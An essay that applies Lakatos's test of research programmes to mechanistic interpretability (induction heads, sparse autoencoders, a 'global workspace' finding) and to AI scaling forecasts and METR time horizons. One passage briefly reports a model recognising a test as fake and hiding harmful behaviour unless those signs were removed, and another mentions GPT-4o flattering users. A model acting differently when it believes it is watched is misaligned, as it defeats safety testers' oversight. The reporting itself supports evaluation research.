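Interventions test one explanation at a time. Lakatos judged a whole series of theories by whether the changes researchers make after a failure lead to new predictions. Mechanistic interpretability has now had enough failures to make his test worth applying.

Interpretability researchers haven't agreed on a hard core, but most of their work assumes that networks contain features and circuits that people can understand. To test this, they need further assumptions, which form the protective belt. From 2022 to about 2025 the main ones were that:

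- each feature is a direction in the network's internal activity;
- a network has more features than neurons, so their directions overlap (this is superposition, the crowding that Liu and colleagues used to explain scaling laws);
- a method called a sparse autoencoder can recover the directions.

According to *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (Sharkey, 2025), researchers mostly looked for meaning in single neurons until about 2021, but many neurons responded to several unrelated things. Researchers then gave up the assumption that each feature has its own neuron, rather than concluding that networks don't contain understandable features.

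### Induction heads

The field's best-known prediction about circuits concerns in-context learning, a language model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, might do most of this learning in large models. They measured in-context learning as the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than one layer, this drop grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 during a short period early in training, when induction heads also formed.

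Something else could have caused both changes, so they tested a consequence of the mechanism. An induction head looks for tokens by what came before them. This normally takes two layers, one to pass information about each token to the next position and one to search. An attention head searches by comparing lists of numbers called keys, and Olsson and colleagues let each key include part of the previous one:

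new key = s × this token's key + (1 − s) × the previous token's key

Olsson and colleagues changed the transformer so that each attention key is mixed with the previous token's key, in a proportion between 0 and 1 that is learned in training. With this change, a one-layer model should be able to form induction heads and learn in context, which it normally does very little. It did, and deeper models began learning in context earlier than before. This is a good novel prediction, although it appeared in the same paper as its result. Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that the evidence was much weaker for large models, because they hadn't removed heads from their largest ones.

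Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads by removing heads from 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They mainly measured few-shot learning, in which a model sees ten solved examples of a task and then has to answer a new one. To find function-vector heads, researchers average a head's output over many prompts for one task, then insert the average into a prompt whose example answers have been shuffled. If this makes the right answer more likely, the head carries information about the task.

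Removing function-vector heads damaged few-shot learning more than removing induction heads did. Removing induction heads also seemed to do damage at first, but some of them were function-vector heads too. When Yin and Steinhardt kept the strongest function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with over a billion parameters did about as little damage as removing random heads.

The original measure, the drop in loss between early and late tokens, gave a different result. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected it more than removing function-vector heads did, though the gap narrowed as models grew. Researchers had used "in-context learning" for two different abilities. The 2022 hypothesis is still open for the ability Olsson and colleagues measured, but it is probably wrong about few-shot learning in larger models.

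Yin and Steinhardt also looked at models saved during training. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started out behaving like induction heads, but none changed in the other direction. They suggest that induction heads are a stepping stone to function-vector heads. This doesn't explain the function-vector heads that never behaved like induction heads, and *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) had already found that some of the heads involved don't continue repeated random text. But the suggestion implies that blocking induction heads during training should hinder the development of function-vector heads. Because this prediction is new, the suggestion is theoretically progressive in Lakatos's terms.

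### How superposition works

Suppose a network has two neurons and needs to represent three features. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

a = (1, 0),  b = (−½, √3/2),  c = (−½, −√3/2)

A later layer measures how strongly a feature is present by multiplying each neuron's activity by the feature's number for that neuron, adding the two results, and setting a negative total to zero. If only a is present, the activity is (1, 0). The total is 1 for a and −½ for both b and c, whose readings are therefore set to zero, so all three readings are right. If a and b are both present, the reading for each is ½ instead of 1. If all three are present, their contributions to the activity cancel out and every reading is zero.

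This arrangement works well only for features that rarely occur together. If each of the three is present 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, two or more coincide in only about 0.03 per cent of cases. The arrangement also explains the neurons that seem to have no clear meaning. The first neuron responds to all three features, even though the network keeps them distinct.

### How sparse autoencoders work

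A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that researchers train to find the directions. They:

1. run the original network on a lot of text and record the activity x at one layer;
2. calculate f = max(0, Wx + b), where f is a list with many more entries than x;
3. rebuild the activity as x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where each d is a direction;
4. adjust W, b and the directions to minimise

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

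5. read the passages that make each entry of f largest, and guess what its direction represents.

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activity, and the second penalises large entries, which encourages the autoencoder to use only a few directions at a time. The reasoning is that if the activity is a sum of a few directions from a long list, the accurate description with the smallest penalty should use those same directions.

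If superposition is right, breaking down a layer of neurons should yield more understandable features than the layer has neurons. In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic broke down a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including one for DNA sequences. Most of the features they examined made sense to people.

But the method has faults that follow from the formula. If a feature has strength a and a direction of length 1, the autoencoder minimises (a − f)² + λf. The best f is a − λ/2, which is always too small, an error researchers call shrinkage. One solution, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps the k largest entries.

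A more serious fault is that the description with the smallest penalty may not be the right one. Suppose a model represents the word "short" with two features at right angles, one for the word and one for beginning with s, each with strength 1. Using both gives a penalty of 2λ. A single direction halfway between them needs a strength of √2, so its penalty is only 1.41λ. The autoencoder may therefore learn the combined direction, and its entry for words beginning with s then won't activate on "short". In 2024 David Chanin and colleagues found this pattern in real language models and called it feature absorption. TopK doesn't remove the problem, since the combined direction still uses one entry instead of two.

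Autoencoders also leave a lot out. In 2024, OpenAI researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activity with an autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The model then did about as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute.

### Tests of the autoencoders

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test on a practical problem, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. A detector that uses a few meaningful features should do better on unfamiliar requests because it depends less on accidental patterns in its training examples. The team compared such detectors with a linear probe, which learns a single direction from labelled examples and measures how far the model's activity points that way.

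The linear probe was almost perfect, even on unfamiliar requests. Detectors that used about 20 autoencoder features did well on familiar requests but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders on conversations narrowed the gap but did not close it. The team then cut back its work on autoencoders. These results count against the assumption that autoencoders recover the most useful features, but they support the assumption that features are directions, because a linear probe is a direction.

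Also in 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on untrained language models with random weights. To score the features automatically, they had a language model describe each one from examples, then checked how well the description predicted where the feature would appear. The scores were similar for random and trained models. A random network still preserves some of the structure of its input text, so an autoencoder can find sensible patterns that training didn't produce. Finding thousands of readable features is therefore a weak test of whether researchers have understood what a model learned. Heap and colleagues recommended routinely comparing results with random networks and measuring how abstract the features are.

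Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose tested whether different training runs find the same features. They trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on the same activity from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting point. The runs shared about 30 per cent of their features. TopK autoencoders, which remedy shrinkage, found less consistent features across runs than autoencoders trained with the older penalty.

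Supporters can reply that a model has millions of features and each run finds a different sample of them. This may be true, and researchers can test it by combining the features from more and more runs. Later runs should eventually add few new features. If they keep adding many, the features are probably just different ways of dividing up the same activity. Paulo and Belrose already advised treating them as a useful description rather than a list of what the model uses.

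### New predictions in 2026

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found readable directions without an autoencoder. They started with the words that a model might say. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in its activity would affect the final layer, at the same token and at later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

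J = average of ∂(final activity) / ∂(activity at this layer)

Combining J with the model's output weights gives a direction for every token in the vocabulary. The averaging identifies what the activity makes the model more likely to say in general, rather than its effect in one prompt.

The researchers took their main idea from global workspace theory, which holds that the brain makes a small selection of information available to many processes at once. If a language model does something similar, the directions that let it report a concept should also carry reasoning steps it never writes down.

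Researchers prompted the model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The direction for "spider" became active in the middle layers, though the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the direction for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, swaps like this produced the expected answer 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in Haiku 4.5.

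Swapping the animals took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the answers. This is evidence against the idea that the "spider" direction already contains some of the answer "8", because the two swaps should then take effect at the same depth. Gurnee and colleagues also tested tasks that shouldn't depend on the workspace. They gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" across the words of the accompanying question. The model then named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

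Other swaps often failed. When the researchers changed a country, month, animal or number and asked various questions about it, 76 of 192 swaps produced the expected answer, or 101 at double strength. Number swaps did poorly, perhaps because the model handles small numbers outside the workspace or because the method finds the wrong directions for them. Either explanation would protect the theory, but it would count as progress only if it predicted something else that turned out to be true.

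The most surprising prediction was that training a model to say something different when interrupted would also change its behaviour when it isn't interrupted. This should happen if the model reasons with representations of things it might say. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour also improved in the same situations without the interruption, and removing the new representations largely reversed the improvement.

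These results need replication elsewhere, though Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. It is also hard to tell which predictions came before their results. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the brain theory, note in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the report was still changing during their discussions with Anthropic, partly in response to their questions.

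The workspace account could also be mistaken while its predictions remain reliable. The swaps require only that report and reasoning use some of the same directions. The brain theory involves separate processors that compete for access, but Gurnee and colleagues say they don't claim this for language models.

### The score so far

| Prediction | Made beforehand? | Result | What changed afterwards |
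|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer models with altered keys will learn in context | Yes, in the same paper | Confirmed | Nothing |
| Induction heads do most in-context learning in large models | Yes | Open on the original measure, probably wrong for few-shot learning | Function-vector heads became the main explanation of few-shot learning |
| Layers contain more readable features than neurons | Yes | Confirmed by a weak test | Larger autoencoders |
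| Autoencoder features detect harmful intent better on unfamiliar requests | Yes | Wrong | DeepMind cut back work on autoencoders |
| Autoencoder features show what training taught the model | Implied | Similar scores on random networks | Proposals for random controls |
| Different runs find the same features | Implied | About 30% shared | Some researchers treat features as one useful description among many |
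| Swapping an unspoken step changes the answer | Order unclear | 70% of 50 prompts in two models | Two possible explanations for failures with numbers |
| Training on reflections changes uninterrupted behaviour | Yes, by Anthropic's account | Confirmed by Anthropic | Nothing yet |

By Lakatos's test, superposition was a progressive change, though its confirmation now looks weaker than it did in 2023. Most later changes to autoencoders only repaired known faults, so by early 2025 that branch of research was degenerating. The 2026 results are progressive, but they came from a different method, so they don't make the autoencoder research progressive.

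The hard core is very difficult to refute, since one understandable circuit anywhere is enough to support it. Relying on interpretability requires a stronger claim, that researchers can understand most of what matters for a particular behaviour. There is still little evidence for that claim in large models. Gurnee and colleagues' directions, for example, account for at most about 10 per cent of the variation in a model's activity.

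### Is the whole effort misguided?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that researchers are looking for simple mechanisms where none exist. A large model's weights take up terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to follow has to leave out almost everything, probably including unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI researchers should start with large-scale patterns, as meteorologists do when they predict the weather without tracking every molecule.

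Hendrycks and Hiscott also say that the field has a poor record, and they call the returns "roughly nonexistent". In 2021 researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern disappeared with different data. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months studying one ability of a 70-billion-parameter model, but its explanation worked less well when the format of the questions changed slightly.

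Their argument about size is convincing for whole models, but a single behaviour may still have a short explanation. They prefer representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons and uses them to change a model's behaviour. Like mechanistic interpretability, it assumes that concepts have readable representations, so the dispute is mostly about whether researchers also need circuits.

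Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies that these networks should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists study without despairing, because people built the networks and can inspect every part of them. He also lists practical benefits; for example, the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for state space models, a different type of language model. If he is right about this, the discovery was useful even though induction heads probably don't explain few-shot learning.

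Potts concedes much more about safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering users excessively, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, interpretability played no part. Potts writes, "I still don't have a success story to point to here." Gurnee and colleagues have since reported a result that comes closer to a success story. They found signs that a model recognised a test as fake, and when they removed those signs, the model sometimes showed harmful behaviour that it had otherwise hidden. This would be useful to a safety tester, though Anthropic was studying its own models.

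Sharkey agrees that the field is in trouble but wants to rebuild it. He draws on the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who argued that scientists share a way of working, or paradigm, until unexplained results build up and they lose confidence in it and look for another. In Sharkey's account, research on single neurons was the first wave of interpretability, and research on autoencoders was the second, which entered a crisis in 2025 because researchers couldn't say exactly what a feature was and larger autoencoders kept splitting features into smaller ones.

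Sharkey tentatively proposes a third wave based on parameter decomposition, which divides the network's weights instead of its activity. The parts must add up to the original weights, and each input should need as few parts as possible. He argues that this could prevent endless splitting, because the weights limit how finely they can be divided. It would also change the hard core by making mechanisms fundamental and defining features as whatever activates them. He admits that the methods aren't yet robust or scalable enough to show that this works. Kuhn's account explains why researchers became dissatisfied, but by Lakatos's standard the new approach still has to predict new facts.

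### The turn to usefulness

In December 2025 Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a different response, a shift from mainly trying to reverse-engineer networks to what they called pragmatic interpretability. They would choose an important problem, find a measurable task that stands in for it, and try simple methods first, such as asking the model questions, reading its written reasoning and using linear probes. A more complicated method is worth using only if it does better than these.

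The team's new approach is best described as instrumentalism about methods. It keeps the practical goals in the definition of understanding that Nanda had helped Sharkey and colleagues write, but no longer requires knowledge of mechanisms. The change isn't degeneration in Lakatos's sense, because the team stopped repairing autoencoders and didn't make excuses for them. It isn't a new hard core either, since a standard for choosing methods isn't a claim about what networks contain.

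For someone choosing a tool now, this is sensible, and in the harmful-intent test it led to the better detector. But a probe chosen for its record on today's requests may fail on a new kind. Testing it on unfamiliar requests helps only if they resemble the ones that will cause trouble, and an account of the mechanism could help researchers choose which requests to test.

### What would change minds by 2029

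The strongest result for mechanistic interpretability would be a correct forecast of an unexpected failure. Researchers would examine a model's internals, publish a prediction of how it will behave on a kind of input nobody has tried, and let another team test it. Their predictions should compete against those made with linear probes and by behavioural testers on the same budget. If the researchers won several such contests, on models from different companies, that would answer most of Hendrycks and Hiscott's case.

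If researchers run these contests properly and knowledge of mechanisms still adds nothing, Hendrycks and Hiscott will look right about where research funding should go. Their case would also be stronger if researchers couldn't reproduce the 2026 results on other companies' models.

Parameter decomposition should find the same parts in separate runs on the same language model, and removing the part that stores one fact should not affect unrelated facts. If the parts vary between runs as much as autoencoder features do, Sharkey's third wave will share one of the second wave's main problems.

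The pragmatic approach would gain support if methods chosen because they had been useful kept working on new models and unfamiliar requests. If the methods failed where a mechanistic explanation had predicted they would, Nanda and colleagues would have a practical reason to return to studying mechanisms.

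## Is the scaling programme still predicting new facts?

Companies pay for larger training runs because they expect more capable systems, not because they want a lower loss. The scaling programme therefore depends on two claims, that loss falls predictably as compute grows and that useful abilities improve as loss falls. Forecasts of loss have been fairly accurate. The link between loss and abilities is harder to test, and since 2024 much of the improvement in language models has come from sources other than larger training runs on text.

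### Can anyone falsify the scaling hypothesis?

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, call these claims the weak and strong scaling hypotheses. The weak hypothesis is that loss on unseen data falls as a power law of training compute. It is easy to falsify, since the loss could level off or follow some other curve. But Rushing and Gomez-Lavin find it uninteresting, because few people would care about loss if it were unrelated to what models can do.

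The strong hypothesis is that new abilities emerge unexpectedly as the error falls. Its supporters argue that a model can predict text very well only by compressing the regularities in it, and that the best way to compress them is to simulate the world that produced the text. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin reply that nobody can falsify the hypothesis as it stands. If a larger model gains a new ability, supporters count it as a success, and if it doesn't, the ability may still appear in the next model. To test the hypothesis, someone would have to say before training which ability will appear and at what scale.

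The critics are right about the version they attack. But Lakatos allowed a programme to have a core that no single result can refute, as long as its supporters keep making risky predictions around it. OpenAI had already made such a prediction. Before GPT-4 finished training, the company recorded a forecast of how often the model would solve certain programming problems, based on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. By OpenAI's account the forecast was mostly accurate, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group of problems.

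Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also doubt that the usual tests measure abilities at all. People who do well on one part of an IQ test tend to do well on the others, which is why psychologists think the test measures something general. Language models' scores don't show this pattern, so an IQ score of 150 for GPT-4 means very little. This objection applies to any forecast of a test score, however accurate.

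### Sudden jumps

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They gave examples of tasks, such as judging logical arguments, on which models seemed to make no progress until they reached a certain scale and then improved sharply.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the loss is L on every token, the model gets each token right with probability e^(−L) and the whole answer right with probability e^(−10L).

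| Loss per token | Tokens right | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 45% | 0.03% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 61% |

The loss halves at every step, but the share of fully correct answers barely changes at first and then rises rapidly. Schaeffer and colleagues made an apparent jump in GPT models' arithmetic disappear by counting wrong tokens instead of right answers. They also produced apparent jumps in image models by choosing a stricter metric.

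The jump still matters to anyone who needs the whole answer. But if an ability depends on loss in a known way, people can forecast it, so the reply suggests how to make the strong hypothesis testable. The reply doesn't cover every case. *Small-Scale Experiments* reports that a careful choice of score removes only some of the irregularity.

### Forecasting test scores

The usual method has two steps. Researchers forecast the loss from compute, then convert the loss L into a test score with an S-shaped curve. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) gives it as

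score ≈ a × σ(b × (L − l₀)) + c,  with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where a, b, c and l₀ are constants fitted for each test. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that this assumes the average loss is enough to predict every score. It isn't always enough, because, as *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes, models with identical loss can differ substantially on tests.

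Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Performance on only 18 of them (39 per cent) improved smoothly enough to fit a straight line once the loss was suitably rescaled. On the rest, performance worsened as models grew, improved and then declined, jumped suddenly, was too noisy, or showed no trend. Small choices in the setup also affected the results. In one case, measuring the loss on computer code instead of web text reversed which of two training datasets seemed better for question answering. In another, scores on a common-sense test rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in a second, which offered a different number of answer choices.

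The 39 per cent figure is not the share of abilities that people can forecast. A task that follows a clean S-shaped curve may count as a failure by this standard, since the early part of the curve looks flat. One task that seemed to have no trend showed one in a study that covered a wider range of losses. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites a 2025 finding that loss tracks ability well across different model designs, as long as the training data stays the same. So a company that changes its training data needs new pilot runs to forecast its test scores, even if its forecasts of loss still work.

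Tests on which small models score near zero are harder to forecast, because there is no trend to extend. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, made such tests easier by giving the models part of the solution. They then fitted one formula to every combination of model and hint:

score = σ(β₁ × C + β₂ × H + β₃)

Here C is the logarithm of compute and H is the size of the hint. The full version has extra constants for a minimum and maximum score. The formula implies that multiplying compute by a given factor always has the same effect as enlarging the hint by a fixed amount. Suppose that ten times the compute has the same effect as seeing another fifth of the solution. If a small model scores 26 per cent after seeing three fifths of the solution, a model with 1,000 times the compute should score 26 per cent with no hint.

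Van Adrichem and colleagues used models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations to forecast how a model trained with 10²³ would score on school mathematics problems. The larger model scored 25.9 per cent. Their forecast, which used hints from a second, stronger model, was within 3 percentage points, while a standard scaling law missed by 13. Across several families of models and three tests, their median error was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for the standard method.

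This is the kind of prediction that Rushing and Gomez-Lavin asked for, but the large models already existed, and the researchers chose the formula after seeing how whole model families behaved, including the large models. A forecast for a model that nobody has trained yet would be a more severe test.

### From larger training runs to reasoning

Developers first train a language model to predict text (pre-training), then adjust it for use (post-training). In reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, the model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to successful attempts. From about September 2024, developers used this method to produce reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer and so use more compute for each answer.

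The research organisation Epoch AI described the effect in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Most developers had previously spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. By Epoch's rough estimate, new post-training methods gave the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. If GPT-4.5 cost about $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training could match it.

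Epoch thinks that OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, though the exact figures are uncertain and exclude the cost of experiments. Earlier GPT models had each used roughly 100 times as much as the one before. Continuing that pattern would have taken about 10²⁷ operations, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

The old relation between pre-training and test scores had not obviously failed. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow fitted a trend to eight Llama 3 models that Meta released in 2024 and extended it to GPT-4.5, which had about ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as the trend implied. On this evidence, companies moved to post-training because it was a cheaper way to improve, not because pre-training had stopped working.

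### Extension or rescue?

Lakatos would ask whether the programme's supporters predicted this change or fitted it into the programme afterwards. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that use more compute, such as learning and search, eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Searching through possible answers uses compute when a system is working rather than training, so his claim broadly covers reasoning models. But he didn't predict when such methods would win or how quickly they would improve.

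Some researchers were more specific. In 2021 Andy Jones measured the exchange rate for programs that play the board game Hex, and found that ten times the training compute could replace about fifteen times the compute used during play. By 2024, others had studied how language models improve with repeated attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

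1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent attempt has a 5 per cent chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right rises to 40 per cent with ten attempts and over 99 per cent with a hundred. The gain is useful only if someone can tell which attempt is right.

However, in June 2024, three months before the first reasoning models, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin still defined the scaling hypothesis in terms of training compute. *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5*, a forum post from before GPT-5, did predict that training runs would grow more slowly and that most gains would come from better software. But it predicted that the slowdown would come after GPT-5 rather than with it, because of limits on land, energy and construction. The trend was roughly as predicted, but if Epoch is right, it had a different cause.

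If the programme's hard core is the claim that general methods improve with compute, reinforcement learning extended the programme in a direction some of its supporters had already suggested. If the core is the claim that ever larger pre-training runs give the best models, GPT-5 is a counterexample. Supporters who held the narrower claim about pre-training before 2024 and the broader one about compute afterwards rescued the programme by changing its core.

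The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that much of the recent gain probably comes from tools attached to the models, such as programs that run and check code, rather than from scaling. If he is right, the gains support combining language models with conventional software, which he has long recommended. Researchers could test this by giving old and new models the same tools. If the old models then performed nearly as well as the new ones, the tools would explain most of the gain.

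The change led to new predictions. Epoch cited an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. Starting at 1 per cent of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training in eight months, and tripling it after that would roughly double the total compute budget. In September 2025 Epoch therefore predicted that this growth could not last much more than another year, and that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. As a further consequence, *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicted in early 2026 that progress on long tasks would slow in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning came to take up a large share of compute. These predictions could fail, so in Lakatos's terms the change was theoretically progressive.

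### Trends that outlasted their causes

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, produces the best-known measure of progress on long tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how researchers time human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then fit a curve to a model's success rate against those times. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. A two-hour horizon therefore measures the difficulty of the tasks, however long the model spends on them.

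*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster in 2024. The rounded figures below come from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
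| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 (OpenAI's first reasoning model) | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 4 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 months |

The trend continued and became steeper while its main cause changed. But the last figure is very uncertain, because METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Even if the GPT-5 figure were exact, the doubling time since then could be from about six weeks to eight months. METR had too few tasks that the model couldn't do, and it now warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 5 of the 31 long tasks had measured human times, and the rest relied on estimates.

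Equal multiples of time aren't equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the rise from GPT-4 to o1 less impressive, but not the faster rise that followed, because those later steps were harder. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, so claims that progress is speeding up depend on the choice of scale.

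Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, shows a similar pattern. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to the pace since 2024. The writer Ramez Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the horizon at 80 per cent success. If that rule holds at the current pace, horizons would double about every four months.

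Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster growth on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these subjects, which makes reinforcement learning easy to apply. Epoch found no acceleration on a fourth test, WeirdML V2, which used a set-up that developers had not trained for, but it had too little earlier data to rule out acceleration there.

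By late 2026, the use of AI in AI research may also have been driving progress. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on the company's version of Epoch's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research but considered that figure very uncertain.

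METR also warned that the index measures tasks that are easy to check and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't verify the conclusion. The case also depends on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi concedes that the public models alone could show a one-time jump without a lasting change of pace.

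### Tests and real work

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did worse on work that needed judgement. METR's staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

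The gap seems to be large in ordinary work too. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates the horizon from figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own employees' tasks. At 80 per cent success, his estimates are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on the test scores are 33 and 41 times as long.

Part of this gap arises because METR times testers who don't know the project they are working on. Someone who does could be up to ten times as fast, but that would still leave a gap of three or four times. Naam also had to adjust OpenAI's figure for faulty tools and unclear instructions, and employees may hand over harder work as the models improve, which would hide some progress. But he found that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extension of METR's trend implies. If that continues, the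 trend is a poor guide to the work that people most want to forecast.

### How far to extend a trend when its cause has changed

A long trend is good evidence about the near future on the same kind of task. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* reports a forecast, made in early 2026 from METR's trend, of a 24-hour horizon at the end of the year. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. From there, even the old doubling time of seven months would give about 32 hours by December, and a doubling time of four months would give about 68. The 24-hour forecast was too cautious because it added only a little to the long-run trend. The forecast of a slowdown, which relied on the mechanism, had not come true on METR's tests by November 2026 either, although it has until the end of 2027.

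We can't tell from the record how long this will last. Pre-training needs more text, reinforcement learning needs more problems with checkable answers, and AI-assisted research may have limits that nobody has measured. Each time one source of progress became less important, developers had another ready. But the straight line on the chart is no evidence that they will find the next one, just as the Titius–Bode rule's success with Uranus was no evidence about how Neptune formed.

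Knowing the causes does help in deciding where the trend applies. If reinforcement learning drove the recent gains, they should be largest where a computer can check the work and smaller where success is a matter of judgement. METR and Epoch found this pattern. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar trends outside software, including in self-driving and computer use, but at very different levels and with less reliable data. Someone forecasting legal or scientific work should therefore start from a record of that work rather than from the software chart.

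### What would count as degeneration

The programme is still predicting new facts, but its most precise predictions concern loss and test scores. It would be degenerating if supporters began to count every improvement as a success for scaling, whatever caused it. This is easy to do because "compute" can mean pre-training, post-training, the computation used to produce each answer, or the training of a larger model that generates training data for a smaller one. Supporters should say which they mean before seeing the results.

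Epoch's arithmetic predicts a slowdown, so a slowdown alone wouldn't mean the programme was degenerating. It would be a bad sign if developers increased reinforcement learning tenfold, gained much less than they had expected from their small runs, and then credited the next improvement to a kind of scaling they had not mentioned before. It would be worse if this happened several times and none of the explanations led to a forecast that came true.

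Changing the test can protect the programme in the same way. METR has good reason to add harder tasks when models complete the old ones. But if models did badly on the new tasks and supporters quoted only the tests that still showed exponential growth, the trend would seem to continue because of how they selected the tests. To avoid this, forecasters could name the tests, the amount and kind of compute, and the expected scores before a large model's training begins. They should include tasks that need judgement, and say in advance how large an error would make them give up the formula.
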